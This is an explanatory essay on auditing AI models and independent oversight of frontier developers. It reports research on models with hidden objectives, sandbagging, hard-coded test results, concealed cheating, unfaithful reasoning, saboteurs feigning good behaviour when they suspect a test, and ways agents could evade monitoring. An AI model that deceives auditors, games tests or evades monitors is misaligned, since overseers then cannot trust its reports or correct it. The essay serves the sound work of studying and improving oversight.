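Four teams audited the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity. The data helped because it could explain odd behavior. Suppose an auditor notices that the model ends an answer about photosynthesis by recommending a film. She then searches the training data for film recommendations and finds made-up research reports about what reward models rate highly.

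Four teams are too few to show much about access in general. If access had made no difference and only one team failed, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the weights. That team also lacked the training data, so the game can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 follow-up, adds that auditors differ in skill and can't play again once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, since real training data are unlikely to describe the model's fault.

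The game shows that people can find a hidden objective in a model far too large for anyone to understand as a whole. The fourth team's obstacle was probably secrecy, because other people with more information answered the same question about the same model.

### Replaying the game

To get around the shortage of human experts, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. When software ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and searching the training data were key to finding the objective, which is consistent with the human teams' results. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

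The Llama version's biases were harder to detect from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two black-box techniques from the original study. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other makes it continue a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original model, these revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. On the Llama version, both rates were close to zero.

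Examining the model's internals gave the researchers more evidence. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that became active when the model recommended a film, urged someone to vote or added needless decimals, and also when it processed the invented documents. In the original Llama, however, the feature had mostly responded to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have ignored it. The researchers did not run a game with this model and don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

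### Larger benchmarks

One model with one secret may be unusually easy or hard to audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the auditor, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, it got the behaviour right in 35.5% of runs.

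The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% and did not need the weights. A helper model wrote many fragments of text, and the audited model continued them. Tools that did use the weights were less successful, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training to hide it | White-box tools (average) | Text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
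| From documents about it | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| From documents about it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | About the same as chat alone (34%) | Modest gain |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

These results look odd because anyone who has the weights can also use every black-box method, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights as strictly stronger. But an auditor can have the weights without being able to use them well. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool gave the AI auditor a strong clue by pointing to the format of programming-contest problems,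 but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue, so part of the problem here is an expertise gap.

"Black-box" access in these studies also includes more than an ordinary customer gets. Several of the tricks require control over the raw text that the model continues, including the first words of its own reply, and many chat products don't offer this. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets, for example to answer as if the user were a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's sex. When they supplied the opening words of a confession, a small auditing model could guess the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the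 secret leaves no trace in the model's internal activity.

Black-box methods do much worse when a model's outputs contain no clue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game in which a red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged (performed worse in a test than they could) unless they received a password. The hardest to detect were trained to copy the answers of a weaker model, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly using black-box methods and probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They got two right after they were also allowed to train the models, according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary with added commentary.

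The red team had confused the probes by giving models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In an analysis after the game, when the auditors knew the answers, probes did significantly better than black-box methods. This result is encouraging, but auditors outside the game don't know the answers in advance.

Training access was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. But harmless models improved as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method would still be good enough for a regulator who only needs to know how capable a model is. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers often don't get training access.

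### How researchers look inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Neurons do much of this updating. Each neuron has its own fixed list of numbers. It calculates how strongly to respond to the current token, multiplies its list by that strength and adds the result to the token's list. If a neuron's list is (2, 0, −1) and the strength is 3, it adds (6, 0, −3). Researchers can study which texts make a neuron respond and which words its list makes more likely. They can also switch it off and see what changes.

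For years, many researchers considered single neurons a poor starting point for interpreting a model. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that re-express a model's internal activity as a set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each has one clear meaning.

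Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as these features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

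The essay attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that many seemingly unrelated jobs are a single job that has grown. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single job and whether one includes weak responses.

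An Anthropic study from November supports part of it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But someone inspecting a neuron may still need the context to know what its contribution means. One neuron makes the single name "John" more likely both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about John the Evangelist.

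Even if each neuron is readable, a model can use too many for a person to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that when one model they tested used only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons at each layer, its predictions became only slightly worse. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token, or 2.56 million neuron responses for an answer of 200 tokens. The number also grows with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, though they are a smaller share of its total.

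So even if every neuron had an accurate one-line label, an overseer would have much the same problem as with Rotterdam's 500 trees, since she could read each part but not follow how they work together. The labels could also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Switching neurons off to see what changes is a better test of a label than whether it sounds right.

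### What a readable neuron says about a decision

Suppose a city uses a language model to advise on applications for a heating allowance, and the model recommends refusing one. An auditor finds that a neuron that responds to foreign birthplaces was active while the model processed the file. She knows that the model detected the applicant's birthplace, but not whether it affected the advice.

To find out, she can switch the neuron off and run the case again. If the recommendation changes, she has evidence that something the neuron contributes affected it. If it stays the same, she has learned little, because other neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. She could test the same suspicion more directly, and without the weights, by replacing the birthplace in the file and rerunning the model.

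The neuron is therefore most useful as a lead. In one group of AuditBench models, an AI auditor using chat alone discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and discovered the bias in eight runs. With black-box tools, it discovered the bias in 15, but an auditor who has both kinds of lead can compare them.

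Weights can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in the model's answers. Some developers try to make a model safer by training it to forget hazardous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An overseer who only asked the model questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. The same study found that neurons, though readable, are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

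As with a published rule, knowing which neuron caused a refusal leaves open whether the refusal was justified.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reflects what produces the answer, it partly solves the problem of complexity, because an overseer can read a few paragraphs instead of millions of neuron responses.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. In one test, a fictional employee demanded that a model release another AI system without permission. The model's reasoning included the words "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly identified all three saboteurs and two harmless models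 within two hours. Working alone, the agent surfaced only one saboteur. It had flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but lost them when it summarized about 2,100 transcripts.

Models can also fail to mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Cywiński and colleagues cite the same study for cases in which models exploited leaked test cases for coding problems without disclosing it.

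The hint experiment is a hard test for written reasoning because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. A model has more difficulty leaving out the steps of a long calculation that it can't do without writing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about complicated plans than about simple influences such as an applicant's name or birthplace, but a refused applicant often needs to know about the simple influences.

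Training can also make a model's explanations less truthful without changing its behaviour. Before the concealment stage, Sheshadri and colleagues asked the Llama version why it had also expressed a percentage as odds. It correctly attributed this to a bias in reward models. After that stage, it said it simply found odds a helpful way to express probabilities, although it exploited the biases as much as before. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI saw a similar effect in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about them.

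Companies also keep some of a model's reasoning secret. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the full reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. The competition argument resembles Northpointe's, since a rival could use the full reasoning to train its own model. The monitoring argument is better, because a company that publishes the full reasoning has a reason to train the model to make it presentable, which could make it less truthful.

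But that only justifies keeping the text from the public. An auditor could read the raw reasoning confidentially without creating the same pressure. If a model refuses someone a loan, the summary is another post-hoc explanation, like those for credit scores, and she can't compare it with the raw reasoning. Her obstacle is secrecy, because she needs no special training to read a page of text.

### When a model recognizes the test

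The saboteur that wrote about its hidden goal also wrote that the request might be a test, in which case refusing would build trust and might give it more autonomy for real sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

Auditors test a model to predict how it will behave in normal use. The prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real cases. If it behaves the same way in tests, 100 tests have about a 63% chance of catching the harmful behavior. If it recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 5%, and auditors would need about 2,000 tests to get back to 63%. If it recognizes every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of tests will catch the behavior.

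Having the weights does not by itself solve this. In an ordinary program, a reviewer could look for the line that checks for a test, much as Adams found the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software. In a language model, recognizing a test may involve thousands of neurons that also do other things. The weights fully determine what the model would do outside the test, but the auditor usually can't work this out by reading them. She has to run the model on examples, which is still testing. The model's written reasoning may not help either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns models that recognize tests without writing that they do.

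One response is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well an AI auditor's coding scenarios could pass for real use. When they gave the auditor real codebases, instructions and tool descriptions, the scenarios' win rate against real conversations rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested model's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Perhaps it had not been behaving better in the less realistic tests, or perhaps the new ones were still too easy to recognize as tests. An outside auditor would need the company to share this kind of material, which is a separate request from access to the weights.

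Auditors who have the weights can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it would in normal use. They could confirm that this worked because they had trained the difference into the model themselves. An auditor of a company's new model doesn't know how it behaves outside tests, so if it still behaves well after its activity is altered, she can't tell whether it is harmless or still recognizes the test.

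## Who may examine frontier models, and what they may publish

The teams in the auditing games received whatever access the organizers wanted to compare. Outsiders examining a real frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, get only the access that its developer grants or the law requires. The developer may also control what they publish, so important findings may never reach the public.

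### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made the case that auditors need more than permission to query a model. With the weights, they can attack the model more effectively, study its internal activity and retrain it. With what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, they can read the developer's records of how it trained the model, how people use it and what its own tests found. An evaluator may have either kind without the other, so the rows of this table are not strict steps:

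| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What she still cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on | What unreleased models can do |
| An API (a connection for sending inputs by software) before release | Whether the model can do particular tasks | A limit on its abilities, if it succeeds at too many tasks |
| Internal models and their raw reasoning | How models that only staff use behave, and what they write beforehand | Whether the company's safeguards would stop them |
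| The weights | Whether reading or retraining the model brings out hidden behaviour | What the developer intended and already knows |
| Private reports and answers to questions | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence | Whether the company left other evidence out |
| Employee-like access | What happens in practice, from records that nobody selected for her | Anything that nobody at the company can measure |

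In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API before its release. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated could do. Completing a task shows only that a model is at least that capable. Evaluators need tasks that the model fails to complete in order to find its limit, and METR concluded that it would have to build more hard tasks before testing alone could establish one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

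METR had seen more in a pilot exercise. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning, the kind of text that OpenAI had hidden from o1's users. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked from five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator can test a company's reasoning this way, but the company still chooses most of what the evaluator reads.

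Employee-like access reduces that dependence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that the company's risk report that month disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. An outsider with access to internal systems might have found this gap, which could not have been found from the company's earlier statements. But access does not guarantee discovery, since Anthropic's own staff had it and did not notice the gap for months.

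Close inspection can also lead to corrections. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several ways an agent could evade the system, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the exercise began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

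Evaluators need no permission to test a model whose developer has published the weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, and the three done without company involvement were all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. But evaluators who download weights do not get the training records, and they may also lack the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a test of the model alone can mislead.

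### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, as it explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but METR has the widest access and the strongest right to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

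The table compares these terms with the older ones under which METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report:

| | METR's October review (older terms) | METR's team inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal version of the risk report | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Within the scope agreed with each |
| Questions | One section of the report | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | Within the agreed scope |
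| Redaction | Anthropic could remove anything | Anthropic can remove material in categories set in advance, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

OpenAI's approach depends less than Anthropic's on one organization's skill and judgement, but its weakness is that assessors must keep to an agreed scope. An assessor studying monitoring who notices something odd in the training data may not be allowed to pursue it. METR's team at Anthropic has a broader task, so it is more likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about, though six people can pursue only a limited number of leads.

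Before the Anthropic arrangement started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too close to the company, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant would generally have to decline to audit people she had lived with or dated.

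The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment for its assessments, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It may therefore be able to manage without Anthropic's goodwill, but it would lose its access too. Gyges also suspected that the plan was an attempt to evade oversight, which is harder to believe after METR publicly criticized Anthropic in its October and November reviews.

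### Reasons for keeping things back

Companies guard weights most closely, because someone who steals them has the whole model and can train away its safeguards. Every outsider with access is another possible route for a thief. The worry is reasonable, since in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator can study weights without taking them away. The 2024 paper on black-box access proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for this purpose, and experts in patent cases already read source code on a secured computer at the owner's premises. METR's team likewise works on Anthropic's equipment.

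The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some findings from the public. If evaluators discover how an agent can escape monitoring, a detailed description could help someone repeat it. That risk justifies withholding the details until the company has fixed the fault, and perhaps permanently if the method would work elsewhere, but it doesn't justify hiding that the fault existed.

Of the reasons for secrecy, competition is the hardest to judge. Anthropic says it cannot share some information for commercial reasons, such as details about computing power and training. It can also defend this secrecy on safety grounds, since a rival that learns how to train models faster will reach dangerous capabilities sooner. But a company with purely commercial motives would make the same argument, and the public has no way to tell whether the safety concern is sincere.

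In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She treats competition as one reason to publish, because companies have legal and social difficulty sharing details privately with competitors and so learn about each other's safety work mainly from what each publishes. They cannot copy a good method and test it on their own models if the report describing it is vague. She also wants outside scientists to help set standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast. And if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or was too friendly to the company.

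Her argument is convincing for monitoring and alignment methods. It is weaker for evidence about how quickly a company's research is speeding up, because the facts that reveal the danger may also reveal how to go faster. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and acknowledges that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face omitted its prompts and code.

Someone still has to decide which redactions are justified. Anthropic itself decides whether a passage belongs to a protected category, whereas the credit-scoring firm in CK's case had to leave that decision to an authority or a court. An AI company and its evaluator could agree on a similar arbiter for disputed passages. This would be a small burden if disputes were rare, and the public would have even more reason to want an arbiter if they were common.

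### What METR doubted in October

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. One section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. The company's previous report had rated this risk "very low". The contents page outlines the argument in four linked claims: models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities; the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm; severe misalignment that affects everything a model does and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely; and safeguards would probably stop much of what remains.

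In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it had serious reservations about how Anthropic had reached the same conclusion. These reservations involve different obstacles to oversight.

One obstacle was secrecy. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report, and after reading them in the internal version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could correct this by publishing the examples, or at least a fair summary of them.

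METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Publishing every result would not remove this doubt, because it would not make the methods better at detecting high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, the chance that the risk is high falls only from 10% to about 7.6%. With better methods that missed a high risk only 10% of the time, that chance would fall to about 1.2%.

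This doubt comes from the complexity of the models. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes. An evaluator who has the weights cannot settle either question just by reading them.

It is less clear which obstacle led METR to call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic may have had better evidence that it left out, in which case the obstacle was secrecy, or nobody may have had such evidence. METR could not easily tell which, because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight", solely on the internal report. Some of their doubt about Anthropic's methods may also come from these limits.

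METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. This is a reasonable basis for a judgement about July, but it gets weaker with each more capable model. It was also difficult to establish by testing alone, since METR had been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5, one of the two main models in this section of the report. (The contents page identifies the other only as "Model 2".)

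### More access, less to show for it

In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive non-public data. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

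Anthropic had a veto over the October review but redacted nothing, so its formal rights do not reliably predict how much the public learns. It most likely made redactions in November because METR saw far more commercially valuable material then. The redactions may also have been broader than the October announcement implied. EconoTimes described categories set in advance, whereas METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. The accounts may differ because METR's work began before the newer terms applied, or because the categories are wide.

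METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Like Wisconsin's warnings about COMPAS, the table gives readers reason to be careful but doesn't let them work out how much the missing evidence would change their view.

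One disclosure shows why it is useful for an outsider to read the private report. The public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was true of the central estimate, but it gave readers little indication of how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

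METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated R&D. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain, so full publication would not have produced one agreed answer. That uncertainty is a reason to publish more, because outside scientists might have thought of a better interpretation, and readers could have judged whether METR's interpretation was sound.

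### Access that a company cannot refuse

All these arrangements depend on consent, and the EU has gone furthest towards replacing it with law. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks. They need not do this if a model is similar to one already found safe enough or if they cannot find suitable evaluators. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access to released models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules when publishing their findings. The companies send their full safety report to the European Commission's AI Office, but have to publish a summary only if doing so helps to deal with the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details from it.

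The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses. These powers could end secrecy between the company and the regulator while leaving the public with only the summary. Rost also cites criticism that the drafting of the code favoured industry over civil society.

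In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

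None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had shared a draft of its own that would have overridden them. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic has also promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

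Advocates of mandatory access often point to nuclear power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before creating a regulator that could inspect plants and see proprietary information. The comparison supports a legal right of entry, which would answer Gyges's main objection to METR, but it is less helpful for deciding what inspectors should do once inside.

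### Rost's six forms of opacity

Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, from April 2026, offers a general account of why entry might not be enough. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed those of its overseers, and found a different form of opacity in each:

| Form | What blocks oversight | Example | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
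| Proprietary | The holder conceals a method that people could understand | COMPAS | Yes |
| Complexity | The institution has more to review than it can manage | The US medical regulator, FDA, with over 1,250 authorized AI devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical rules, away from democratic debate | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody can verify AI abilities as inspectors count centrifuges | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
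| Adversarial | The system recognizes a test and changes its behaviour | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | A company sets its own rules, tests itself and interprets the results | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

Rost uses "complexity" mainly for a regulator's workload rather than for a model that even a specialist cannot follow. He draws his main boundary before the last two forms. He argues that in the earlier forms the system is passive and new information changes what an overseer can see, while in the last two, either the system adapts to the examination or the company that discloses the information also controls what it means. The boundary does not quite fit his own table, since he also thinks that disclosure fails for the epistemic form.

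The argument about adaptation is strong for frontier models. Rost cites evidence that they recognize safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80%, and access to the weights does not reliably solve this problem. But disclosure can still work when a system adapts, since a programmer with Volkswagen's source code could have found the part that recognized emissions tests. Disclosure fails when a system adapts and is also too complex for anyone to find the adaptation.

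Before the embedded evaluators arrived, self-reference described the companies' position quite well. Anthropic wrote its own risk thresholds, assessed its own models against them, and even included Claude's review of the assessment. METR's presence partly changes this. Rost borrows three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: an outside body must be able to get information, demand a justification and impose consequences. METR now gets a great deal of information. It can criticize Anthropic's justification in public, though Anthropic controls much of the evidence that METR can quote. The only consequence METR can impose is embarrassment.

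Rost names findings that would count against his pattern, such as a highly capable system whose opacity disclosure can cure. The examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report come close, because a trained reader understood them and only the company's choice kept them from everyone else. Simple software can also fit the pattern poorly. New York's medical examiner wrote the DNA program FST, described its method to courts and put it to use, and for years no outsider read the code. That arrangement was nearly as self-referential as an AI company's safety policy, even though the software was ordinary. These cases don't refute Rost's categories, since he allows several forms to occur together, but they suggest that the form of opacity depends less on a system's capability than his ordering implies.

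Rost concedes much of this. In his sample, the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell which causes the problems. He rated each arrangement on six requirements, such as legitimacy and accountability, and counted how many were strained or failing. Criminal sentencing had three, the FDA one, the EU AI Act three, the UK institute four and voluntary commitments all six. The FDA oversees more sophisticated software than COMPAS, the tool used in sentencing, but did better, probably because it has legal powers and long experience. The UK institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything or stop a release. Rost admits that ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit the counts about as well, and he made all the ratings alone.

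The EU's new powers or the SAFE AI Act could create a strong institution to oversee frontier models. Its work would show whether oversight fails because institutions are weak or because the models are too complex. If it obtained the withheld examples and the redacted evidence, Anthropic's control over disclosure would no longer be an obstacle. If its specialists still could not say whether their tests would detect a higher risk, weak institutions would no longer explain the failure.

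## Checks that need neither disclosure nor understanding

A regulator's specialists may not understand how a frontier model works even with full legal access to it, and most applicants and courts will never get such access to any system. People in either position can still measure a system's results, demand mathematical proof that its owner used it consistently, or restrict how anyone may use it.

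### Error profiles

An outcome test, such as ProPublica's comparison of COMPAS scores with later arrests, needs only a list of decisions and a way to find out which were right. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg build such tests around an error profile, meaning the rate of each kind of mistake in each group. They define the mistakes from the viewpoint of the person judged. A false positive gives someone a benefit she does not deserve, and a false negative denies her one she does. (Most writing on COMPAS uses the terms the other way round and calls a wrongly predicted crime a false positive.)

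Suppose the heating agency's model has decided 1,000 applications from the city and 1,000 from the countryside, and that 600 applicants in each group are really eligible:

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible but refused (false negatives) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Not eligible but granted (false positives) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| All errors | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
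| All grants | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

If the agency published only the model's accuracy, which is 86% for both groups, nobody would notice that eligible rural applicants are twice as likely to be refused. Finding this out does not require reading the model's 500 trees.

It does require someone to establish who was eligible, usually by reviewing a sample of cases carefully. The sample should be random and include grants, since few people complain about money they should not have received. It also has to be fairly large. If the agency reviewed only 100 applicants from each group, it would expect to find about six wrongful refusals in the city and 12 in the countryside. Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that big in about one review in eight.

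For some decisions, no review can find the right answer. A lender that turns a customer away never learns whether she would have repaid. Arrest records are available but unreliable as a test of accuracy, because a model that copies police biases will appear to match them well. Cofone and Strandburg think it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased if two groups have the same error profile, but this holds only if the answers used to count the errors are unbiased.

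### A presumption in favour of disclosure

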